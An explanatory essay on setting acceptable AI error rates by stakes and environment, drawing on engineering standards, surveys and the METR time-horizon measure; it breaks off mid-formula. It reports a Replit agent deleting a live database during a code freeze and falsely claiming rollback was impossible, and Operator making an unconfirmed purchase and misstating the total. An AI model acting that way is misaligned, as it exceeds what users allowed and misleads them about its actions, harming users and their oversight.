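# Matching the reliability required of AI to the deployment environment

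## Basic terms of reliability, stakes and difficulty

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. How much reliability an AI system needs depends on its deployment context, meaning what people use it for and the environment in which they use it. A program that suggests films can be wrong one time in ten and waste only a few seconds of its user's time, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in a program that sets drug doses. Matching a system to its context takes two estimates. The first is the acceptable error rate, which is the highest frequency of errors at which people may use the system in that context. The second is how often the system would actually make errors there. Aviation, nuclear power and the car industry have long made such estimates, but the practice is new for AI agents, which are programs built on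 language models that carry out tasks by running commands or operating websites. Most of the examples used here to define terms come from two widely reported agent failures in 2025.

### Two agent failures in 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in business software, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the code. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which by SaaStr's count held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told him a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, would not work. This was false. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that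 Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, but the agent's wrong answer had nearly led him to treat a reversible loss as permanent.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent generated an explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results, which is weak evidence of the cause. The conditions that made the deletion possible are much clearer. The agent was working on the live application's database, and Lemkin had not realised this. Within days, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code.

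OpenAI released the other agent, Operator, as a research preview in January 2025. It steers a web browser by reading screenshots and moving a cursor. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had logged it in to his grocery accounts, which had his credit card on file, and he walked away from the computer. A few minutes later his phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, and a tip and four kinds of fee brought the total to $31.43. It reported the order only afterwards and gave the wrong total, $19.68. The eggs were delivered, and the only harm was the money spent.

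OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and conceded that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards. Given the company's own test results, such a lapse was likely sooner or later. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the product, reports that Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it, across 607 test tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The agent failed to ask in roughly one case in twelve. The confirmation rate for purchases alone may have been higher or lower.

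### Capability and reliability

Both agents were competent. Replit's had written a working application from a conversation, and Operator had set new records on two tests of browser use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*. Yash Kumar, who worked on new products at OpenAI, told AARP, the American association for older people, that Operator could do a lot of things and "also fails miserably at a lot of things". The first part of his remark is about capability, which is what a system can do at its best, however often it fails. The second is about reliability, which depends on the system's failures as well as its successes.

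An agent can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. Suppose it completes the task on 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, which is nearly certain. The chance that it succeeds all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A single success in a demonstration can establish the capability, but a firm that runs the task ten times a day would get through only about 35% of days without a failure.

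Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite both incidents as evidence that benchmark scores are a poor guide to behaviour in use, and they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of model releases. They argue that greater capability guarantees reliability only at the limit of perfect accuracy, where a model that is always right is also consistent. Below that limit, two agents with the same score can behave quite differently. An agent that is right 60% of the time may fail on the same 40% of tasks at every attempt, so its owner can identify those tasks and give them to someone else. Or it may have a 60% chance of success on every task, so its owner can't predict which ones it will fail. The argument seems right, although the room for such differences shrinks as accuracy rises. The distinction still matters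 for very accurate systems because, in some uses, all the harm comes from the last fraction of a percent of cases.

### Error, failure, hazard and risk

Engineers distinguish between "error" and "failure", which everyday speech treats as synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a user receives departs from correct service. It defines an error as a wrong state of the system that may lead to a failure, though many errors never do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a later standard that also counts human actions with an incorrect result as errors. The wording varies between standards, but the distinction is useful for AI agents because a check can catch an error before it becomes a failure. For an agent,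 an error is a wrong output or action, and a failure is an error that gets through to the user or the world. If Operator puts the wrong shoes in the basket and the user spots them at the confirmation prompt, Operator has made an error but no failure has occurred. The catch rate is the share of errors that a person or a check stops before they do harm.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm to health, life, assets or the environment. In Lemkin's case the hazard was the agent's access to the live database, which was present before the agent issued any destructive command. Separating the databases, as Replit then did, removes this hazard. The agent is no less likely to issue a wrong command, but the command destroys test data and little else. In Fowler's case the hazard was the stored credit card, which he had not thought about when he logged in.

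Severity measures the possible consequences of a hazard. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. Both definitions come from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk for medical devices, and the US regulator, the FDA, also uses them in training slides. Counting errors helps estimate only part of the probability of harm and doesn't measure its severity. Before Operator's release, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday use and found 13 errors. Eight could be reversed within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medication set for the wrong date. The 13% error rate counts all of these equally, though the wrong reminder could cause a patient to miss a dose,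 while the wrong food item affects only a meal. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary file-management agents. Both succeed at 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other occasionally deletes shared documents permanently.

Harm can also occur without any failure, so a low failure rate is weak evidence of safety if the specification leaves out the harm in question. Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. If the car does so by forcing another driver to brake hard, it has met that requirement but still put someone in danger. Safety therefore needs its own requirements, such as a limit on how sharply the manoeuvre may make other road users slow down or swerve.

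### Reliability needs a stated environment

The definition of reliability ends with the words "in a stated environment", and they carry much of its meaning. The international definition that NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts has a similar clause: an item must perform as required for a given time and "under given conditions". (NIST is the US standards agency, and it is now revising the framework from which this text comes.) Without that clause the number does not exist. A system's failure rate is an average over the tasks it meets, weighted by how often it meets each kind:

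failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here each f is the failure rate on one kind of task, and each w is that kind's share of the work. The failure rates depend partly on the system, but the shares depend only on the environment.

*Computer Use Gains Momentum*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the model underlying Operator at launch succeeded on 87% of tasks in WebVoyager, a test of web browsing, and on 38.1% in OSWorld, a test of complex work across websites and desktop programs. It therefore failed on 13% and 61.9%. In an office where nine tasks in ten resemble WebVoyager's and the tenth resembles OSWorld's, the agent would fail on 0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 61.9%, or about 18% of the work. If the proportions were reversed, the same model would fail on about 57%. These scores are from early 2025 and current agents are much stronger, but their failure rates can be averaged in the same way.

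An agent's environment is hard to describe. Rabanser and colleagues list three things that the classical definition of reliability presupposes: a clear notion of failure, an operational profile (the distribution of demands the system will meet, given by the w's), and a bounded set of operating conditions. They argue that agents currently lack all three. If an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route, it is unclear whether it failed. It may meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software and data around it keep changing. They conclude that researchers should measure what they can now, such as how consistently an agent behaves across repeated runs, while the formal definitions are still being developed. That is sensible for comparing agents, but it does not give a buyer the probability of failure in the buyer's own setting. The buyer can get that number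 only by narrowing the setting until someone can describe it.

### Stakes and difficulty

The two features of a deployment context that matter most are its stakes and its environmental difficulty. Stakes are how much harm an uncaught error can do, including how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Environmental difficulty is how much the setting makes errors more likely or harder to catch, for example through long tasks, varied or changing conditions, or hostile parties. Either can be high while the other is low, but they are easy to confuse because the most alarming cases are high in both.

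| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Making a meme from a picture | Setting a medication reminder for the right date |
| **Hard** | Comparing egg prices across grocery sites that reveal their fees late | Building an application for nine days on a live customer database |

People tend to overlook tasks that are easy but high-stakes. Entering a date is one of the simplest office tasks. Fowler found that Operator got a date wrong on a calendar, which is a nuisance for most appointments. OpenAI's testers found the same kind of error in the medication reminder, where the task was just as easy but the stakes were higher. Price comparison, by contrast, is hard but low-stakes. Operator did it badly, partly because Instacart's checkout screen probably hid some of the fees, and the bill was $31.

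Stakes also depend on the deployment environment, not only on the task. Lemkin's database could be recovered because a rollback existed, and the same deletion with no backup would have been far worse. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. Teams said they release agents to their own employees first, which lowers the stakes because errors do less harm and people are at hand to notice them. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and such short runs lower the difficulty.

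OpenAI's later testing also sorts errors by stakes. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives Operator's successor an overall confirmation rate of 91%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and a rate of 100% for financial transactions. The overall rate is no better than Operator's. The rate for financial transactions is more informative to someone with a stored credit card, but OpenAI published no matching figure for Operator, so these numbers don't show how much, if at all, the agent improved on payments.

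Stakes affect the error rate that people should accept, and difficulty affects the rate that a system achieves. Whether difficulty should also change the acceptable rate is disputed. The argument that it should relies on the human benchmark, which is the error or harm rate of competent people doing the same task in the same conditions. People also make more mistakes in hard conditions, so a limit set for easy conditions could exclude a system that does better than any available person. The argument against is that an error injures someone just as badly when the task is hard. On this view, a system should be kept out of any setting that pushes its error rate above what the stakes allow.

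Difficulty can also lower the acceptable error rate. When errors are hard to catch, more of them become failures, so a system has to make fewer errors to keep harm at the same level. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that requirements should rise with autonomy: an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody checks it.

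Regulators and developers have had to sort systems into tiers while this dispute continues, and they use different criteria. Medical device regulators sort by intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting that a maker declares for a product. Authorities approve self-driving cars by operational design domain, the industry's term for the stated conditions in which an automated system is designed to work properly. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, sort by capability. For example, OpenAI graded Operator on four kinds of dangerous ability before releasing it.

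## How the stakes set an acceptable error rate

The harm an AI system does through its errors depends on how often it acts, how often it errs, how many of its errors get past the checks, and how much damage each of those does. The product of these four is the harm to expect over a given period:

expected harm = number of actions × error rate × share of errors not caught × harm per uncaught error

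Anyone who can state how much harm is tolerable can then solve for the error rate:

acceptable error rate = tolerable harm ÷ (number of actions × share of errors not caught × harm per uncaught error)

Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles 10,000 refunds a day, and the retailer will accept losses of up to $500 a day from the agent's mistakes. An uncaught error costs $50, and staff catch 90% of errors before the money goes out. The acceptable error rate is 500 ÷ (10,000 × 0.1 × 50), or 1%. At that rate the agent makes 100 errors a day, staff stop 90 of them, and the other ten cost $500.

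If the catch rate falls to 50%, half of all errors get through instead of a tenth, so the agent may make only a fifth as many, and the acceptable rate drops to 0.2%. If the catch rate stays at 90% but each uncaught error costs $5,000, the acceptable rate is 0.01%, or one error a day.

A harder environment can reduce the acceptable error rate by lowering the catch rate, even when the refunds are worth no more than before. Fraudsters may submit receipts that look genuine to both the agent and the staff, or a holiday rush may leave clerks with less time for checks. A small drop in the catch rate matters most when the rate is high. For example, a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors that get through, which halves the acceptable error rate.

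Catch rates can be much lower than people assume. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 pilot study of mammogram reading, radiologists judged 78% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and only 28% when it was wrong. Without the AI, they were right 61% of the time. The AI may have made its mistakes on harder images, so its influence may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, the catch rate to use in the formula is 28%. If the retailer's staff did no better, the agent's acceptable error rate would be about 0.14%.

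The formula's main weakness is that it relies on averages. An average loss of $50 could mean that every error costs $50, or that one error in 1,000 costs $50,000 and the rest cost nothing. In the second case, the retailer, with ten uncaught errors a day, would lose $50,000 about once every 100 days. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar calculation in their safety score for agents. They multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtract the result from one. But they leave this score out of their overall reliability figure because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still get a good average. They treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint, which seems right whenever a single error could do more harm than the affected person or firm could absorb.

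### When an agent may act without review

The retailer could also have a clerk review every refund before payment, or let the agent pay without review. Suppose a review costs R and catches every error, and an error that goes through costs L. Without review, the expected loss on each refund is the error rate times L. Skipping the review is cheaper when

error rate < R ÷ L

If a clerk's review costs 50 cents and an error costs $50, the agent may act alone as long as it errs on fewer than 1% of refunds. For refunds where an error costs $5,000, the limit is 0.01%.

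The rule's least realistic assumption is that review catches every error. If it catches only a share c of errors, the limit becomes R ÷ (c × L), which rises to 1.1% for a 90% catch rate and 3.6% for the radiologists' 28%. The case for skipping review therefore gets stronger as review gets worse. This is correct as a comparison between poor review and no review, but both may be unacceptable.

The cost of a review has to include the customer's wait and any valid refunds that the clerk refuses. The retailer must use the error rate and loss for the particular refund, because averages over all refunds would let the agent pay large, doubtful claims unchecked. If the agent's confidence is well calibrated, so that it succeeds on 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, the retailer could apply the rule case by case and send only the doubtful refunds to a clerk.

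The rule also assumes that whoever saves money by skipping the review bears the resulting losses. At an error rate of 1%, the agent's mistakes would cost $5,000 a day without review. Having clerks review all 10,000 refunds would also cost $5,000 and, at a 90% catch rate, would prevent only $4,500 of losses. A retailer that is losing its own money should therefore skip the review. But if the errors take money from customers, the retailer has no right to make that choice for them, and a $500 cap on daily losses may be justified even though enforcing it costs more than it saves.

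### How engineering standards turn severity into rates

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long based permitted failure rates on the harm a failure could cause. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels for safety functions, such as a system that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

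| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

(Rabanser and colleagues give the limit for level 4 as 10⁻⁵, which is the strict end of the on-demand band.)

People account for severity when they decide how often a given harm may happen. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate a burst once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed, which is the strict end of level 2. In the refund formula, the equivalent limit applies to the share of errors not caught. Staff who miss one bad refund in ten would fall just short of level 1.

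Hourly limits are very demanding for a system that acts often. The refund agent makes about 417 decisions an hour, so even the most lenient hourly limit in the table, 10⁻⁵, would allow it one dangerous error in about 42 million decisions. Refunds don't require that level of reliability, but an agent that operated valves at the same pace might.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. The usual limit per flight hour is one in ten million for hazardous failures, the next most severe class, and one in 100,000 for major failures.

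Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from past accident records. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one occurrence per billion hours.

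Anyone who divides a harm budget among several kinds of error has to add up the separate limits to find the total risk allowed. Koessler and colleagues write that the US once limited the risks of debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each. It later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total rose only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch company could now offset a higher risk of debris with a lower risk of blast.

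ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, explicitly accounts for the environment. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), for exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (up to 4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (up to 3). A total of 10 gives the strictest level, D, which requires random hardware failures to stay below one per 100 million hours. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed scores 10 because it could kill, can happen on any everyday trip, and leaves the driver almost no way to avoid a crash. In a car park at walking pace, the same fault might score 1 for severity and 2 for controllability, which would bring the total down to 7, or level A.

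Controllability, or how able people are to prevent the harm, corresponds to the catch rate in the refund formula. Of two equally severe faults, the less controllable one gets the stricter requirement.

### Three rules for acceptance

All these calculations need a tolerable level of harm, and there are at least three ways to choose it, which can give very different results. Suppose hospital clerks copy medication orders into patients' records. They miscopy one in 1,000 typed orders and one in 100 handwritten orders. An error costs $500 on average, and software that did the copying would save $1 an order in wages. For simplicity, assume that nobody checks the records afterwards.

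| Rule | Highest error rate, typed orders | Highest error rate, handwritten orders |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 50 cents of expected harm per order | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Balance of costs and benefits | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Human benchmark | 0.1% | 1% |

A fixed harm limit does not change with the difficulty of the task. Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. The best argument for such limits is that people set them in advance. A company that has already built a system has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable, and an existing limit makes that harder. Fixed limits also let regulators compare different dangers in the same units. However, Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may respond with artificially low risk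 estimates.

A more basic problem is that a fixed limit ignores what happens if the hospital doesn't use the software. Suppose the software errs on 0.5% of handwritten orders, five times the limit. The hospital then keeps its clerks, who err on 1%, so a rule meant to protect patients results in twice as many errors as the software would make.

If the hospital weighs costs against benefits, it accepts the software when the savings exceed the cost of any extra errors. At $500 per error, a saving of $1 per case offsets a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the error rate, so the software may do somewhat worse than the clerks in both conditions. The strongest argument for this rule is that the savings can be used elsewhere. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) ask whether a slightly less accurate program might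 be worth having if it freed scarce radiologists for more complicated scans. One objection is that the hospital keeps the savings while the patients suffer the errors. Another is that the calculation needs a price for injury and death, which many people are unwilling to set.

British safety law uses a version of the balance that favours safety. Risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", and courts have taken this to mean that a duty-holder must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose an extra check in the hospital costs 20 cents an order and prevents 12.5 cents of expected harm. A plain balance would reject the check, but the British rule would probably require it. Nuclear regulation combines this test with the fixed limits, applying it to risks between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable.

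The human benchmark allows the software one error in 1,000 typed orders and one in 100 handwritten ones. It compares the software with what would otherwise happen, and nobody has to put a price on a life. But it carries over human failings. People may have tolerated one error in 100 only because nobody could do better, and if careful design could bring the software down to one in 500, the benchmark gives its maker no reason to do so. The result also depends on which humans serve as the benchmark, a question that British law has had to settle for self-driving cars. A competent clerk who can't read an order will telephone the doctor, and if the measured human rate leaves such calls out, the software gets credit for guessing when a clerk would have asked.

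The choice between the rules should depend largely on who would do the work if the AI system did not. When people would otherwise do it, as in a busy emergency ward, a system that makes fewer errors than they do reduces harm, and a fixed limit that excludes it is hard to defend. When the work can wait, or nobody needs to do it, the human error rate in hard conditions does little to justify the system's errors. The hospital could also require typed orders, in which case it would have no reason to accept one error in 100 from staff or an AI system.

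### What the public accepts

Surveys suggest that most people want machines to do better than humans. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China which of a range of accident frequencies they would accept. One group judged human-driven cars and the other self-driving cars. By comparing the frequencies that equal shares of each group accepted, they inferred that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than that of current traffic.

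In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea and analysed both countries together. People in both countries asked for a wider margin when lives were at stake. The ratio for fatal accidents was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, compared with 3.5 in both for accidents that only damaged property.

The absolute numbers in these surveys are poor guides to behaviour. Half of the Korean respondents would accept the risk of death from human driving only if it were an eighth of the real risk, and in China the accepted risk was about a ninetieth of the real one. Yet people in both countries use the roads every day. The ratio between the accepted risks for self-driving and human-driven cars may be more reliable, since the same reluctance affects both answers.

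Even the ratio may partly reflect disbelief in safety claims. In a follow-up, Liu, Wang and Vincent told students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had the average safety record of human drivers. The students trusted the car less, and this explained their lower acceptance of its risk more than fear did. Someone who doubts a carmaker's safety claims will ask for a margin, which good evidence might shrink without changing the person's values.

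Newer British results also show a demand for a safety margin, though a smaller one may be enough for many people. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people by the consultancy DG Cities. Only 3.7% would use a self-driving car slightly less safe than a competent and careful human driver. The share rose to 36.8% for an equally safe car, 56.5% for a slightly safer one and about three in four for a much safer one. Few respondents knew how dangerous the roads already are. Their average guess for the number of people killed or seriously injured in 2023 was 11,402, compared with an official figure of 29,711.

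Comparing an automated car with the average driver is especially unpersuasive. As *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) recounts, Nees found in 2019 that most people rate their own driving as above average, so a car that drives better than average still seems to them a worse driver than they are. Participants in workshops for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) became more willing to accept a "careful and competent" human standard once they understood that it was higher than the average. They also tended to hold such a driver to a standard that no real driver meets, assuming that he or she would have avoided whatever accident they were discussing.

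Lenskjold and colleagues asked staff in a Copenhagen radiology department what error rate they would accept in diagnosing knee arthritis from X-rays. On average, the 44 people in the analysis would accept 11.3% from human readers and 6.8% from AI. In an earlier test, the department's AI program had erred on 13% of cases, while human readers had differed from experts on 10–14%. The program did about as well as the human readers, but its error rate was about twice what staff would accept from AI. The survey sample was small and came from one department. The experts who set the correct answers can also disagree, so some of the errors attributed to the program and the human readers may be differences of opinion.

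*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, from 2021, found similar demands in eye care, dermatology and radiology. Of the clinicians surveyed, 64% wanted AI that screens for disease to outperform the average specialist, and 80% wanted this of AI that helps a specialist reach a diagnosis. The harm formula would imply a higher standard for screening, because a specialist can catch a diagnostic aid's errors. The clinicians may have been thinking of usefulness, since a specialist gains little from advice no better than their own judgement.

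Patients do not always hold machines to a stricter standard. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients ranked different ways of deciding on further eye treatment. They cared most about the error rate and about having a second reader check the result, and much less about whether a human or an AI made the decision. They were almost indifferent to whether the second reader was human.

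Some evidence suggests that ordinary users adjust their accuracy standards to the stakes, but there is less evidence that they adjust them to difficulty. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) found that 24.1% of 170 respondents called accuracy "extremely important" in AI tools for work, compared with 8.8% for tools in personal life. The question did not mention error rates, and the stakes of work tasks vary widely.

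In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for a chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If the tool had kept failing at the observed rates, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so participants lowered their bids by much less than the errors warranted. Errors on easy diagrams reduced bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment provides little evidence that users are more forgiving when a tool fails at something hard.

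None of this establishes which error rate is acceptable, because people's answers depend on what they know and how much they trust the figures. But public tolerance affects how much harm a technology prevents, since people will not use a system they reject.

### The argument for deploying imperfect cars

In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, argued that requiring self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers before they go on sale could cost lives. They modelled road deaths under 500 scenarios. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000.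 Waiting did not save more lives over the long term in any scenario.

The immediate benefit of a car that is 10% safer is modest. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so even if such cars had replaced every driver overnight, they would have prevented about 3,700 deaths a year, or 185,000 over 50 years. Most of the 1.1 million therefore depends on the assumption that the cars keep improving, and improve faster if more of them are on the road.

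Large safety gains do not seem to need the mass deployment assumed in the RAND model. Waymo, which runs its own fleet of driverless taxis and does not sell cars to the public, has reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, a figure that the British government cites in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). Early use would still save lives wherever the cars are already safer than the drivers they replace, and the consultation gives what would be lost through delay as one reason against a standard stricter than careful and competent human driving.

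The argument for adopting AI early so that it can learn is even weaker for systems that do not learn from use. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that FDA-approved medical AI is usually "locked", so it gives the same answer on day 100 as on day one. Early adoption improves such a system only if its maker collects the errors and releases a new version.

Kalra herself placed the bar somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. Liu, Wang and Vincent raise the same concern about the RAND proposal. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving start-up when the report came out. Her compromise seems sensible, although neither the model nor the surveys can show how large the margin should be.

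### Software fails systematically

Some safety engineers doubt that a failure rate is meaningful for software. A valve wears out and fails at an unpredictable moment, but its maker can estimate the failure rate from thousands of similar valves. A conventional program with a bug fails whenever the conditions that trigger the bug occur, and otherwise works. ISO 26262 calls such failures systematic, because they have a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and distracts from the design faults that cause the harm.

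The objection is right about methods borrowed from hardware. If two valves fail independently, each once in 100 demands, both fail once in 10,000. But two copies of a program that fails once in 100 demands fail on the same demands, so the second copy adds no protection.

Software can have an error rate even when its faults are deterministic, because the requests that trigger them arrive unpredictably. Suppose the refund agent mishandles every request in one foreign currency, and one request in 1,000 is in that currency. Its error rate from this fault is 0.1%. Like any failure rate, this one holds only for a stated mix of work. Agents built on language models are also partly random themselves, since they may give different answers to the same request.

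For conventional software, engineers meet a higher safety integrity level by using more rigorous methods of design and checking rather than by counting failures. Khlaaf sees two obstacles to doing the same with AI. It is hard to set a tolerable risk for failures that nobody can yet quantify, and many of the checking methods do not carry over, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. If she is right, it is harder to know what error rate a system achieves, and testing also has limits when the target rate is low. Her argument has much less bearing on the acceptable rate, because that rate depends on the harm, and a wrong dose harms a patient equally whether its cause was systematic or random.

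### Many copies of one model

Systematic failure also means that many copies of one model can make the same error at the same time. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a 2024 Swedish study, said that a single radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, but a systematic error in an AI could be catastrophic.

The average error rate does not show whether errors are spread out or happen all at once. In the refund example, an agent that errs independently on 1% of requests costs the retailer about $500 every day. Suppose instead that the agent works perfectly for 99 days, and on the hundredth a faulty update makes it mishandle every request. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent makes 10,000 errors in one day. Even if staff catch 90% of them, the retailer loses $50,000, a hundred days' budget. To catch that share,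 staff who normally stop 90 errors a day would have to stop 9,000, so the catch rate would probably fall. However, a fault on that scale is much easier to notice than scattered mistakes, and the retailer can stop the agent as soon as someone notices it.

Shared errors also weaken automated checking. If the second reader is a copy of the model that made the error, it may make the same mistake, and the check could catch almost no errors of that kind. The eye patients had no preference between a human and an AI checker, which is reasonable only if the two AI systems fail on different cases.

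Equal average error rates therefore do not make a widely used model as safe as the many people it replaces. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators in other industries often set one limit for the risk of death to an individual and a separate one for accidents that kill several people at once. The retailer could likewise keep its average loss below $500 a day and also limit the loss from a single fault. It could release refunds in batches of 500 and have someone check a sample of each batch before paying the next. A fault that affected every refund would then cost about $2,500, provided that the first sample revealed it and staff still caught 90% of errors.

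## How error rates rise in harder environments

The harm calculation gives the error rate that people can accept, but the environment strongly affects whether a system achieves it. Seven features of an environment are likely to cause errors: long tasks, varied cases, change over time, faulty tools, ambiguous instructions, hostile parties and delayed feedback. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

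### How errors compound over long tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent must update 100 linked records, it gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the whole job. If mistakes are independent, it completes the job correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. More generally, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, where p is the chance of success at each step.

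| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To complete a 100-step task 99% of the time, an agent can make only one error per 10,000 steps. If the task is ten times as long, it can make only one error per 100,000 steps.

These figures assume that the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose it checks each record after updating it and corrects 90% of its errors. Then only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. If the agent instead catches every error and can retry a failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail. That happens once in 10,000 steps, so the agent completes the job 99% of the time.

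Recovery works only if the agent notices the error, can undo the step and has a real chance of doing better the second time. A coding agent that runs tests after each change often meets these conditions. An agent that has emailed the wrong person can't undo the step, and one that misreads a foreign currency will probably misread it again.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributed much of AI agents' progress on long tasks to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems.

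Errors can also make later errors more likely, in which case the simple calculation is too optimistic. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 became argumentative or told users it loved them in long conversations. It also repeated false claims after users had corrected it. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

### METR's time horizons

Few real tasks divide into equal steps. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task the agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

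METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent about six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

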